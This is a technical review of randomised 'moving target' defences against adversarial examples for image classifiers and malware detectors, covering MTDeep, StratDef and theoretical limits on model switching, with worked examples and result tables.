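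### Differential immunity

Sengupta and colleagues use differential immunity to measure how unevenly each attack affects the models in a pool:

*δ* = minᵤ (maxₙ *e*ₙᵤ − minₙ *e*ₙᵤ + 1) / (maxₙ *e*ₙᵤ + 1)

For each attack, the formula compares the highest and lowest rates at which the attack fools a model in the pool. The lowest value across all attacks is the pool's score. The score is 1 if every attack fails completely on at least one model, and close to 0 if some strong attack fools all the models equally often. The added 1s prevent division by zero.

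In the worked example, attack 1 gives 71/91 = 0.78 and attack 2 gives 51/81 = 0.63, so *δ* is 0.63. In the version where the attacks transfer well, *δ* is only 0.07.

The measure is less reliable than these two examples suggest. Adding attack 3 to the original example cuts *δ* from 0.63 to 0.02, although the cap on evasion rises by only five percentage points. A high score can also mislead. Suppose a pool has ten models and faces ten attacks, each of which always fools nine models and never fools the tenth, which is a different model for each attack. Then *δ* is 1, but the best schedule still has an evasion rate of 90%. A defender who has the full table can solve the game instead, which gives the evasion rate directly.

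### Results on images

Sengupta and colleagues first tested MTDeep on handwritten digits, using three types of neural network and a one-step attack on each. The table shows how often each attack caused a wrong label. The rates for MTDeep and for choosing among the networks with equal probability follow from the published rates for single networks.

| Attack built on | Convolutional network | Multilayer perceptron | Recurrent network | Equal probabilities | MTDeep's schedule |
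|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 88.4% | 63.6% | 64.3% | 72.1% | 70.8% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 52.5% | 98.0% | 75.9% | 75.5% | 70.8% |
| Recurrent network | 25.4% | 61.9% | 90.4% | 59.2% | 70.8% |

MTDeep's schedule used the convolutional network 27% of the time, the perceptron 6% and the recurrent network 67%. All three attacks then worked equally well, as in the worked example. The worst error rate was 71%, compared with 76% for equal probabilities and 88% for the best single network. Most of the improvement therefore came from switching between networks, and the calculated probabilities lowered the worst error rate by about five more percentage points.

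The other test used six well-known networks that classify photographs from ImageNet. The attacks were universal perturbations, each a single pattern that fools a network when added to almost any photograph. When every photograph was adversarial, MTDeep classified 42% correctly, compared with 22% for the best single network.

The schedule left out two of the six networks, VGG-F and VGG-16. VGG-16 was probably left out because it was too similar to VGG-19, which MTDeep used most. Attacks on either network fooled the other about 73% of the time, so having both added little variety. Sengupta and colleagues instead say that the schedule avoids highly vulnerable networks, but it used CaffeNet for 17% of photographs, although CaffeNet was the least accurate network and more vulnerable than VGG-16.

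The extra protection reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs. The published figures imply about 92% with this schedule, compared with 95.5% for ResNet-152, the most accurate network. Sengupta and colleagues report a differential immunity of 0.29 for the digit networks and 0.34 for the ImageNet networks, though their table of attacks gives about 0.40 for ImageNet.

A later conference version (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019) included stronger attacks. MTDeep improved accuracy under attack by 21 to 24 percentage points on three image collections. The improvement was 51 points when each digit network had also trained on adversarial examples made against other networks, and Sengupta and colleagues could not explain why it was so large. They also built attacks using a substitute model trained on MTDeep's answers. MTDeep was about eight points more accurate against these attacks than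 against the best white-box attack.

These attacks targeted one network at a time, or a single copy of the whole system. None was designed to fool several networks at once, as attack 3 does in the worked example.

### What happens when the attacker tries again

The payoffs describe a single submission, but MTDeep draws a network afresh for every input. Suppose an altered file always evades A and never evades B, and the defender uses each half the time. The file has a 50% chance of getting through once. The chance that it gets through at least once in three submissions is

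1 − (1/2)³ = 87.5%

In ten submissions it is 99.9%. With a fixed detector, resubmitting the same file gains the attacker nothing.

Repeated draws help the defender when a hardware detector monitors a running program, because the program has to evade detection in every window. But an attacker sending files may need to succeed only once, so repeated draws help them instead. Sending the same file to three employees of a company, for example, gives the attacker three draws.

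Retrying can make switching worse than using one detector. In the original example, attack 1 evades A 90% of the time and B 20%. Suppose every altered file that evades B also evades A. Then 20% of the files always get through, 70% get through only when the defender draws A, and 10% never do. After three submissions, the share that has got through at least once is

20% + 70% × 0.875 = 81%

If fewer files evade both detectors, the share is even higher. Using B alone would have limited evasion to 80% under either attack, however often the attacker resubmitted the same files, so three tries are enough to eliminate the advantage of switching.

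A defender can store the answer for each file and repeat it. But the attacker can trigger a new random choice of detector by changing a byte that doesn't affect any of the detectors, so the defender would also have to recognise near-identical files.

### The worst case for each input

Theoretical studies of randomised classifiers usually allow the attacker more choice than MTDeep does. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of using model *i*, the worst-case risk is

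*r*(*p*) = average over inputs of [max over permitted changes of Σ *p*ᵢ *m*ᵢ]

Here *m*ᵢ is 1 if model *i* mislabels the changed input and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker knows the models and the schedule, and picks the best permitted change for each input separately. The risk is the average chance of a wrong label.

MTDeep's attacker instead must pick one attack from a short list and use it on every input. If every attack on the list stays within the permitted changes, the worst-case risk is at least as high as MTDeep's estimate and may be much higher.

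### The argument for mixing

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) gives a theoretical argument for switching. It studies classifiers that choose between two labels. The attacker has a limit on the size of each change and incurs a penalty, with a weight *λ* between 0 and 1, for either the share of inputs altered or the average size of the changes.

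They prove that this game has no pure Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of non-random strategies that neither player would want to change. Whenever the defender retrains a classifier to be optimal against the current best attack, a different attack becomes the best one. This result requires the penalty, because without it an attacker may lose nothing by altering every input, and a trivial equilibrium can exist.

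The result also means that an attacker has to give up some effectiveness to make an attack transfer, because an attack that has to work against any classifier does less damage than one built for a particular classifier.

Their other theorem shows how to improve on any fixed classifier *h*₁. The defender finds the best attack on *h*₁, then the best classifier against that attack, *h*₂. Using *h*₁ with probability *q* and *h*₂ otherwise gives a lower worst-case risk than using *h*₁ alone, when the attacker's penalty is subtracted from the risk. If the attacker is penalized for the share of inputs it alters, this holds for every *q* between max(*λ*, 1 − *λ*) and 1, so the defender always uses *h*₁ more than half the time. Pinot and colleagues prove a similar result for the other penalty.

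The theorem requires two labels, a penalised attacker who doesn't randomise, and an *h*₂ that is exactly the best response. It also doesn't show how large the improvement is, which could be tiny.

A small example in the study shows how mixing classifiers can work better than adversarial training. Eight attacks succeed against an ordinary classifier. Adversarial training moves its decision boundary, which prevents five of them but allows four new ones, leaving seven. Mixing the original classifier equally with another one halves the success rate of six of the original attacks and allows three new ones that work half the time. The expected number of successful attacks is then 8 − 3 + 1.5 = 6.5.

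Pinot and colleagues turned this idea into a training method. They adversarially trained one network, then trained a second on adversarial examples made against the first. They used the first network with a probability of 80% and the second with a probability of 20%. On CIFAR-10, the pair classified 55% of images correctly under an iterative attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone.

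### A test that missed successful attacks

The improvement did not hold up under a better test. The usual attack on a randomised classifier follows the gradient of the models' average loss. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) identified a flaw in this method.

Suppose detector A depends on only one feature and detector B on only another. To fool either detector, the attacker must change that detector's feature by 0.8, and the total change can have a length of at most 1. The average gradient points midway between the two features, so an attack that follows it changes each by about 0.71 and fools neither detector. Changing only A's feature by 0.8 would fool the pool half the time.

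Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that the usual attack on randomised pools of linear classifiers can miss a successful change. They designed an attack that accounts for each model separately, and proved that it always finds a successful change, if one exists, against linear two-label classifiers that all label the unaltered input correctly. The guarantee doesn't cover neural networks, but the new attack was also much stronger than the usual one against them.

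The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at *ε* = 0.03 for networks of the ResNet-20 design.

| | Usual attack | Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pinot and colleagues' method, two networks | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| DVERGE, three networks used equally often | 43.4% | 14.9% |

A single adversarially trained network was right 45.7% of the time, so Pinot and colleagues' method did worse than the network it was supposed to improve. The same was true for all five network designs and all four image collections in the study. Giving the usual attack ten random starting points didn't reveal the problem, and accuracy rose slightly to 63.0%.

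The DVERGE result is more worrying for MTDeep. Each of the three networks was right about 87% of the time on adversarial examples made against the others, and almost never on examples made against itself. A payoff table built from these figures would give high differential immunity and an expected accuracy of (87 + 87 + 0)/3 = 58%. The actual accuracy was at most 14.9%, because an attacker could find changes that fooled several networks at once. A defender therefore needs to include attacks on the whole pool when calculating a schedule.

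### How much switching can gain

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, prove limits on the benefit of switching. Their results apply to any kind of classifier and to any closed and bounded set of permitted changes, which would include a finite list of features that an attacker can add to a program.

For two models, let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be their separate worst-case risks. Let *D* be the share of inputs for which the attacker can fool either model, but no single change fools both. If

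*D* > |*r*₁ − *r*₂|

then using each model half the time is the only optimal schedule, and its risk is (*r*₁ + *r*₂ − *D*)/2. Otherwise, always using one of the models is at least as good as any mixture.

The example below shows what an attacker can do with 100 malicious files.

| What the attacker can do | Files | Expected evasions, A alone | Expected evasions, B alone | Expected evasions, half each |
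|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fool both with the same change | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Fool either, but only with different changes | 30 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Fool only A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Fool only B | 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Fool neither | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 100 | 60 | 70 | 50 |

Here *D* is 30% and the two risks differ by 10 percentage points, so switching helps. If *D* were below 10%, the defender should use A alone. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that a high *D* is hard to achieve because adversarial examples transfer. The models should also be about equally robust, because switching can't help if one has more than twice the risk of the other.

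The best schedule never uses one model 70% of the time and the other 30%, because this attacker chooses separately for each input. If model A handles more files than model B, the attacker will always target A on files where it can fool either model but not both. Using A slightly less often helps on all these files until the split is even. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that Vorobeychik and Li (2014) found a similar rule for an attacker who tries to copy a classifier through queries.

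For three models, at least one of ten schedules is always optimal. These schedules use one model, two models equally, all three equally, or one model half the time and the other two a quarter each. MTDeep's schedule for digits, 27%, 6% and 67%, isn't among them. It is optimal only against an attacker who must choose one of three attacks for every image, so its probabilities probably depend more on the list of attacks than on the networks.

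For any number of models *M*, numbered from lowest to highest risk, every schedule satisfies

minₖ (*r*ₖ / *k*) ≤ *r*(*p*) ≤ *r*_M

The upper limit means switching can't be worse than using the worst model in the pool. It applies only to a single submission, because an attacker who can retry needs only one model that the file evades. The lower limit means five models with a risk of 60% each can't reduce the risk below 12%, and they reach 12% only if their weaknesses don't overlap.

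Pinot and colleagues originally reported that their pair of networks was 55% accurate under attack, which is higher than the limits allow. Dbouk and Shanbhag report that an attacker can fool the second network on every image, so its risk is 100%. The first network was right 42% of the time under attack, so its risk was 58%. The pair's risk is at least the smaller of 58% and 100%/2, so its accuracy under attack can't be above 50%.

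Dbouk and Shanbhag also developed a better training method, BARRE, which trains each new network on attacks against the pool built so far. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their stronger attack at *ε* = 0.03. All the networks had adversarial training, and the pools contained five networks (four for ResNet-18).

| Network design | One network | Pool of separately trained networks | Pool trained with BARRE |
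|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 42.0% | 45.8% | 47.4% |
| MobileNetV1 | 46.2% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 48.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% |

Switching improved accuracy by three to five percentage points, which is progress after the earlier method failed. Most of the improvement came from training several networks from different random starting points. But if five ResNet-20 networks were all as robust as the first and had entirely separate weaknesses, the theoretical limit would be about 88%. Dbouk and Shanbhag acknowledge that their results are still far below the theoretical limits.

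### When a fixed classifier does as well

The comparison so far has been between a random schedule and the individual models in the pool, but a defender can also combine the models in a fixed way. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any randomised classifier with two labels, there is a fixed classifier whose worst-case risk is at least as low. It also describes where to find such a classifier when the randomness comes from switching models or adding noise.

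With two malware detectors used equally often, the fixed classifier is a voting rule. In the example with 100 files, veto voting, where either detector can block a file, lets through the 20 that can fool both detectors with the same change. If both detectors must flag a file to block it, 80 get through. Switching lets through 50, halfway between the two.

Switching is also halfway between the two rules on false alarms. Suppose each detector wrongly flags 1% of benign files, and the two never wrongly flag the same file. Veto voting then has a false positive rate of 2%, requiring agreement has a rate of 0%, and switching has a rate of 1%. Since switching is halfway on both kinds of error, one of the rules must have an overall error rate at least as low. That rule is veto voting if more than about 3% of files are malicious, and requiring agreement if fewer are.

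The theorem concerns overall risk, so the fixed rule can still be worse on one kind of error. A defender who can't accept a false positive rate above 1% couldn't use veto voting in this example, and might prefer random switching over a rule that lets 80 files through. However, adjusting the detectors' thresholds might achieve the same balance without randomness.

The result doesn't contradict Pinot and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the attacker is penalized for altering inputs. The result also applies only to classification with two labels, which is usual for malware, whereas CIFAR-10 has ten. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) begins to extend the theory to more labels.

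These results are for an attacker who already knows every model, so they don't include any protection that switching gives by making the models harder to copy. They also don't account for the computation that switching saves. In tests with four ResNet-20 networks, BARRE was right 46.4% of the time under attack, while an ensemble that combined all four networks' scores was right 46.3% of the time and used four times as much computation. For small malware detectors, such as linear models and decision trees, running the whole pool may take so little computation that this saving hardly matters.

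## StratDef: selecting the models and scheduling them

MTDeep's game schedules the models in an already chosen pool. StratDef, which Rashid and Such released in 2022 and published in a journal in 2023, also chooses which models go into the pool. Rashid and Such call it the first moving target defence for malware detection, although RHMD had switched between hardware malware detectors in 2017.

Before deployment, the defender trains candidate models, scores them against simulated attackers, selects a pool and calculates a schedule. The deployed system then draws one model at random for each file.

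### Building the candidates

Rashid and Such trained four basic detectors on the same features: a decision tree, a neural network, a random forest and a linear support vector machine. They then made hardened versions using four existing defences:

- **Adversarial training**, which they applied to every type of model.
- **Random feature nullification**, which makes a model ignore a random selection of features, so an attacker can't be sure that a particular change will count. They applied this to every type too.
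- **Defensive distillation**, which trains a neural network on the output probabilities of another network.
- **SecSVM**, a support vector machine that spreads its weights over many features, so that an attacker has to change more of them.

The adversarially trained versions differ in how many adversarial examples Rashid and Such added to the training data, from "0.1%" to "25%" of half the test set's size. On DREBIN, the 5% version had 56 extra examples. By the same rule, the 25% version had 278, or about 4% of the roughly 7,100 apps in the training set. They stopped at 25% because larger amounts took more time and storage and led to overfitting.

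### Simulating the attackers

The defender needs adversarial examples to find out which candidates resist them. Rashid and Such trained a basic substitute model of each type on the detector's own training data, as a grey-box attacker could. They ran 11 published attacks against these substitutes, in 22 combinations because some attacks work only on certain types of model. The attacks produced 4,608 valid adversarial examples for DREBIN and 5,640 for SLEIPNIR.

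Rashid and Such then divided the examples among five simulated attackers. Three of these differ in strength, which depends on the normalised evasion rate, a measure from 0 to 100 explained below.

| Simulated attacker | Adversarial examples it uses |
|---|---|
| Weak | Sets with a rate of up to 40 |
| Medium | Sets with a rate of 40 to 80 |
| Strong | Sets with a rate of at least 80, favouring the most evasive |
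| Random | Any |
| Universal | Only those that apply the same changes to several malware samples |

For each attacker, the defender builds 11 test sets with attack intensities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At an intensity of 0.5, half the files are adversarial, a quarter are unaltered malware and a quarter are benign.

This procedure is circular because the defender chooses the pool by testing candidates against the strong attacker, who uses the examples that most often evade the models in the pool. The defender could avoid this by first rating the examples against all the candidates.

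Rashid and Such also used the same test sets to design the schedules and evaluate the finished system. A real attacker's examples would differ from the ones the defender had prepared for, so these evaluations probably favour StratDef.

### Scoring the candidates

Each candidate receives a "consideration score" for every attacker and attack intensity:

*S* = accuracy + F1 + AUC − false positive rate − false negative rate

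The false positive rate has the same meaning as before. The other terms have the following meanings:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all files that the model labels correctly.
- **F1** combines precision, the share of flagged files that are really malicious, with recall, the share of malicious files that the model flags. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).
- **AUC** (area under the curve) is the probability that the model gives a random malicious file a higher malware score than a random benign file. Guessing gives 0.5.
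- **False negative rate** is the share of malicious files, altered or not, that the model labels benign.

The highest possible score is 3 and the lowest is −2. The table shows the scores of two invented candidates on 1,000 files at an attack intensity of 0.5.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples caught, out of 500 | 300 | 350 |
| Unaltered malware caught, out of 250 | 240 | 245 |
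| Benign files wrongly flagged, out of 250 | 10 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 0.780 | 0.815 |
| F1 | 0.831 | 0.865 |
| AUC (assumed) | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| False positive rate | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| False negative rate | 0.280 | 0.207 |
| **Score** | **2.19** | **2.25** |

Candidate A flags 540 of the 750 malicious files, so its recall is 0.72. It flags 550 files in total, so its precision is 0.98. Its F1, which combines the two, is 0.83.

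Candidate B scores higher than A, despite raising three times as many false alarms, because three quarters of the test files are malicious. Accuracy and F1 therefore depend mostly on how much malware a model catches. On a mail service where 1,000 of a million attachments are malicious, A would wrongly flag about 40,000 files and B about 120,000.

Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of malicious files and the share of benign files that a model labels correctly. By this measure, A is slightly ahead, at 0.840 to 0.837. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) combines balanced accuracy with an F1 measure and a penalty for successful attacks in a robustness index for network intrusion detectors.

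Rashid and Such allow defenders to choose other metrics or change the weights. A defender who can't tolerate many false alarms could first rule out every candidate whose false positive rate on ordinary files exceeds a fixed limit, and then score the rest.

At an attack intensity of 1, the test set contains no benign files, so AUC and the false positive rate are undefined. StratDef uses each candidate's average values from the other intensities instead.

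### Choosing the pool

StratDef has two selection rules. The Best rule takes the highest-scoring candidates at each attack intensity, whatever their family, and Rashid and Such took five. The Variety rule takes the highest scorer from each model family, which gives four models at each intensity. All versions of the same model type count as one family, so the Variety rule can't select both an adversarially trained neural network and an ordinary one at the same intensity.

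For each attacker, the defender then pools the models chosen at every intensity. On DREBIN, the Best rule produced a pool of nine models for the strong attacker: three decision trees, three random forests, two support vector machines and a neural network. For the random attacker, the Variety rule produced a pool of seven, with two models from every family except random forests, which had one.

### Scheduling by equal probability or by rank

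The simplest schedule uses every model in the pool equally often, including models that the defender selected only for other attack intensities. Each model in the nine-model pool would handle 11.1% of files. Rashid and Such included this schedule as a baseline.

The rank-based schedule uses only the models selected for the current intensity. It gives the lowest scorer a rank of 1, the next a rank of 2 and so on. The probability of using model *i* is its rank divided by the sum of all the ranks:

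*p*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ / Σ *r*ⱼ

For five models, the ranks add up to 15. The table shows the resulting schedule on DREBIN under the Best rule, for the strong attacker at intensity 1.

| Model | Rank | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, 10% adversarial training | 5 | 33.3% |
| Random forest, 25% adversarial training | 4 | 26.7% |
| Decision tree, random feature nullification | 3 | 20.0% |
| Random forest, random feature nullification | 2 | 13.3% |
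| Random forest, no added defence | 1 | 6.7% |

All five models are decision trees or collections of them, which suggests why a defender might want the Variety rule. But Variety doesn't entirely remove the imbalance toward tree-based models, since a forest and a tree together still handled 70% of files at intensities of 0.3 and above in the rank-based schedule for the random attacker.

Ranking also discards the size of the gaps between scores. The top model has a 33.3% chance of being chosen whether it leads by 0.01 or by a full point, and the weakest always has a 6.7% chance. If an altered file always fools the weakest model and never fools the others, an attacker who submits it ten times has about a 50% chance of getting it through at least once. A defender might do better to drop a model that is much weaker than the rest.

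### Scheduling by the game

The third schedule comes from MTDeep's game, with a change to the attacker's payoff. MTDeep uses the evasion rate as the payoff, but in malware detection the attacker can make only certain changes, so some attacks produce very few usable examples. A high evasion rate may then apply to only a handful of files.

Suppose two attacks start with the same 300 malware samples. Attack 1 produces 20 valid adversarial examples, of which 18 evade a detector. Attack 2 produces 200, of which 120 evade the same detector. Attack 1 has the higher evasion rate (90% compared with 60%), but attack 2 gets more than six times as much malware past the detector.

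StratDef therefore multiplies the evasion rate by the number of examples and scales the result to between 0 and 100 to get the normalised evasion rate. If 100 stands for all 300 samples, attack 1 scores 6 and attack 2 scores 40, which are the percentages of the original malware that evade detection.

Rashid and Such don't specify how they scale the results, and the choice of scaling method can affect the schedule. If the most successful attack automatically scored 100, attack 2 would score 100 and attack 1 would score 15. The game weighs these numbers against the models' accuracy on ordinary files, so larger values shift the schedule towards models that resist attacks, even if those models are somewhat less accurate.

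Counting examples makes sense for an attacker who wants to get as much malware through as possible. It makes less sense for an attacker with a single piece of malware, who can try every attack and needs only one to work. An attack that rarely produces a valid example may be the one that succeeds on that file.

The table shows the game's schedule on DREBIN for the strong attacker, using the nine models chosen by the Best rule.

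| Attack intensity | Random forest, 25% adversarial training | Decision tree, random feature nullification | Decision tree, 10% adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 48.9% | 51.1% | 0% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0% | 1.4% | 98.6% |

The game leaves six of the nine models unused at every intensity. Ryan, Kurlandski and Mathews (2026), in *Towards moving target defense for IoT malware detection*, point out that StratDef can rely on one model more than 98% of the time in one of its most likely settings. An attacker would then need to evade only that model to succeed almost every time. Ryan, Kurlandski and Mathews call defences with a fixed pool "Naive MTD" and argue that a sophisticated attacker can eventually learn to evade every model in such a pool.

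Dbouk and Shanbhag's result for two models means that either an even split or the better model alone would do at least as well as this split against an attacker who tailors the changes to each file. The 1.4% share for the other tree therefore adds little protection.

### What the defender assumes about the threat

Before StratDef can draw a model, the defender has to decide which attacker and attack intensity to prepare for. If the defender has no information about them, StratDef assumes the strong attacker and an intensity of 1, meaning that every file is adversarial.

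This default guards against evasion but not against false alarms, because at an intensity of 1 the game gives no weight to accuracy on ordinary files. The selection scores still include the false positive rate, but once the pool is fixed, the game would favor a slightly more robust model even if it wrongly flagged many more benign files. On a mail server, where most files are harmless, this could cause many false alarms.

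A defender with better information about the threat can use a schedule meant for a weaker attacker or a lower attack intensity. Rashid and Such suggest that this could also save money, because the defender may not need to train and store the most robust models. The information has to come from outside StratDef, such as from threat intelligence reports, because StratDef can't detect when an attack is under way.

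As with MTDeep, accurate information about a low attack intensity could stop the system from switching. In the DREBIN example, the game uses a single random forest at intensities of 0.1 and 0.2. The rank-based schedule would still use five models from three families at 0.1. At zero, both methods use only the most accurate model.

### Model family as a stand-in for transfer

The Variety rule assumes that models from different families have different weaknesses. StratDef tests whether adversarial examples made on the four basic substitutes fool each candidate, but not whether examples made on one selected model fool another. An attacker with the training data could harden a substitute the way the defender hardens its models, and examples made on that substitute might transfer better than those made on the basic ones.

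Evidence from malware detectors suggests that a model's family doesn't reliably predict transfer. *MAB-Malware* (2020) reports quite high transfer between a decision-tree detector that uses 2,350 features and MalConv, which reads raw bytes, even though they differ in both family and features. Salman and colleagues found much less transfer between their three detectors and attribute this partly to the detectors' different features. StratDef's candidates all use the same features, so differences in features can't reduce transfer between them.

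Attacks can also fail to transfer between models from the same family. In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) measured transfer between image classifiers and used the results to build voting ensembles. One of their most robust ensembles contained three networks of the same design, ResNet-18. One network used images at full precision, and the other two used images with colour values rounded to one or two bits. Rounding wouldn't help with StratDef's features, which are already zeros and ones, but the result shows that a rule allowing only one model per family could exclude a useful combination.

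After later tests of switching defences, Rashid and Such recommend mixing model families because the defences that did so seemed to perform better. However, those defences also differed in how they trained and switched their models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing families.

### Choosing models by measured transfer

A defender could measure transfer directly instead. Ravikumar and colleagues attacked each model and counted how many of the successful adversarial images also fooled each of the others. They used only images that both models had originally labelled correctly, so that ordinary mistakes didn't count as transfer. Transfer rates between two models often differed by direction, so they averaged the two rates and chose the models with the lowest averages.

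In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) first measured transfer between several defended image classifiers. On average, only about 22% of adversarial examples transferred, and in one case the rate was 0.8%. They then used a game to set a schedule, calculating how often to use each defence.

The following example, which isn't from StratDef and uses invented figures, shows how a defender could adapt these methods to malware. The defender has a random forest, a decision tree and a neural network, all of which detect the same 100 malware samples when unaltered. The defender uses these samples to attack each model, and the table shows how many altered samples evade each model.

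| Attack prepared on | Evade the forest | Evade the tree | Evade the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 40 | 36 | 8 |
| Tree | 32 | 40 | 12 |
| Network | 10 | 15 | 50 |

Of the 40 samples that fool the forest, 36 also fool the tree, a transfer rate of 90%. The rate from the tree to the forest is 80%, so the average for this pair is 85%. The average is 20% for the forest and the network, and 30% for the tree and the network.

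Suppose the consideration score ranks the forest first, the tree second and the network third. The next table shows the evasion rate of the most successful attack against several schedules, as a share of the original 100 samples.

| Schedule | Highest evasion rate |
|---|---|
| Forest only | 40% |
| Forest and tree, half each | 38% |
| Rank-based: forest 50%, tree 33%, network 17% | 33% |
| All three equally | 28% |
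| Best schedule for this table: forest 58%, network 42% | 27% |

Adding the tree to the forest barely helps, although they belong to different families. The network is the easiest model to evade on its own, but it is the best model to pair with the forest because few attacks work on both. The rank-based schedule uses the network least and does worse than a schedule that uses all three models equally.

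The table records how often an attack works on its original target and how often it transfers. Both matter because two models that are easy to fool separately may form a weak pool even if their adversarial examples never transfer. *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion from tests on images, finding that reducing transfer within an ensemble isn't enough to make it robust.

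As with MTDeep, the defender would also need to add attacks designed to fool several models at once. Rathbun and colleagues developed such attacks because no attack on a single model worked well against all their defences.

Measuring transfer would take some extra computation, but the defender wouldn't need a separate attack for every pair of models. For StratDef's nine-model pool, the defender could attack each model once and run the resulting examples through the other eight, which would give all 72 transfer rates. The decision trees and forests would require attacks that don't use gradients, but Rashid and Such already used several of these when they built StratDef.

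## StratDef: what the tests found

Rashid and Such tested every combination of StratDef's two selection rules and three schedules against the simulated attackers at every attack intensity. They used balanced sets of 11,120 DREBIN apps and 39,392 SLEIPNIR programs, and kept a fifth of each for testing. StratDef did better than most of the alternatives, but the results suggest that this was mainly because of the hardened models in its pool, and that switching between models helped very little.

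### Results against the strong attacker

In the hardest test, the strong attacker has an attack intensity of 1, which means every file is adversarial. Accuracy is therefore the share of adversarial examples that the detector catches, and the evasion rate is the share it misses. The table shows the results Rashid and Such report for DREBIN.

| Defence | Adversarial examples caught |
|---|---|
| Ordinary support vector machine | 2% |
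| Ordinary neural network | 7% |
| Neural network with defensive distillation | 18% |
| SecSVM | 22% |
| Majority voting | at most 30% |
| Single models with heavy adversarial training | above 50% |
| StratDef, best configuration | 52.6% |

Nearly half of the strong attacker's examples still evaded StratDef. On SLEIPNIR, StratDef's best configuration caught all of them, while majority voting and heavily trained single models each caught more than 90%. All the defences did better on SLEIPNIR, where the attacker could only add features.

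The 100% figure needs some caution, because a detector that labelled every file as malware would also score 100% in this test. False alarms can be measured only at lower intensities, where the test sets include benign files. At those intensities on SLEIPNIR, StratDef had lower false positive and false negative rates than voting did.

Rashid and Such say that StratDef can increase accuracy by more than 50% in the worst conditions. On DREBIN, the gain is that large only when compared with very weak detectors, such as the ordinary support vector machine. Compared with the heavily trained single models, the gain is less than three percentage points.

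### Hardened models or switching

StratDef sends each file to one randomly chosen model, so its expected accuracy on a fixed set of files is a weighted average of its models' accuracies. On average, it therefore can't catch more of a fixed set of adversarial examples than the best model in its pool does. Switching between models can help against an attacker who adapts to the defence, but these tests used examples prepared in advance.

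The full results for the weak attacker on DREBIN show how much a defender can lose by switching. The table again gives the share of adversarial examples caught at an intensity of 1.

| Defence | Adversarial examples caught |
|---|---|
| Random forest, 25% adversarial training | 83.2% |
| StratDef, Variety rule, rank-based schedule | 79.2% |
| StratDef, Best rule, rank-based schedule | 75.0% |
| StratDef, Variety rule, game schedule | 65.9% |
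| Majority voting, Variety pool | 65.5% |
| StratDef, Best rule, game schedule | 64.0% |
| Decision tree, 10% adversarial training | 62.8% |
| Majority voting, Best pool | 60.7% |
| StratDef, Variety rule, equal probabilities | 55.3% |

The random forest, one of the models in the pool, did better on its own than every version of StratDef. With the Variety rule, the game schedule used the decision tree for about 90% of files, although the tree caught 20 percentage points fewer examples than the forest.

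One likely reason is that the game protects against whichever attack on the defender's list does the most damage, while the test mixes examples from many attacks. The tree may have done better against the worst attack but worse on average. If so, the game schedule might do better against an attacker who always used the most damaging attack, but the published accuracy figures don't measure that.

The table also shows that StratDef did better than voting only when its schedule favoured the stronger models. With the Variety pool, majority voting caught 65.5% of the examples, compared with 55.3% for switching between the same models with equal probability. Voting was also more accurate on unaltered files (95.6% compared with 91.1%). A defender could also give the stronger models more weight in a vote.

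Rashid and Such argue that even when StratDef and a single adversarially trained model are similarly accurate, StratDef makes it easier to decide which model to deploy and makes the detector harder to copy. The first advantage comes from scoring the candidate models, and a defender could use the same scores to pick one model and never switch.

### Selection rules and schedules

The choice between the Best and Variety rules made little difference. Against the weak attacker on DREBIN, average accuracy across all intensities was 84.1% for Best and 83.0% for Variety with the game schedule, and 84.4% for Best and 87.1% for Variety with the rank-based schedule. In some tests, the game produced identical schedules for the two pools, so the selection rule had no effect. Rashid and Such attribute the Variety rule's good results to reduced transfer between models, but they didn't measure transfer.

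The schedule mattered more. Switching between models with equal probability did worst, as Rashid and Such expected, because it uses weak models as often as strong ones. The game schedule was the most accurate overall. The rank-based schedule came close, and it did clearly better than the game schedule against the weak attacker at high intensities.

### The strongest model or an unpredictable one

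Against the strong attacker, the game schedule never used more than about 30% of the models selected for the pool. In the configuration that Ryan and colleagues criticise, one decision tree handles 98.55% of files and one other model handles the rest. They think this configuration is likely in practice because StratDef needs so many resources that defenders would mostly deploy it where they expect severe attacks.

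The other model handles only 1.45% of files, so even if no attack fooled it, it would lower the evasion rate by at most 1.45 percentage points. StratDef's performance in this configuration therefore comes almost entirely from one adversarially trained tree.

The game produces such lopsided schedules because mixing models raises the defender's payoff only if it makes the attacks the defender has listed less successful. The payoff doesn't include any benefit from making the detector harder to copy, or from limiting the damage if someone finds a new attack on the most-used model.

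Suppose a new attack always fools that tree and fools each of the other eight models in the pool 40% of the time. The table shows the attack's evasion rate under each of the three schedules for the strong attacker.

| Schedule | Share of files handled by the tree | Evasion rate of the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 98.6% | 99% |
| Rank-based | 33.3% | 60% |
| Equal probabilities | 11.1% | 47% |

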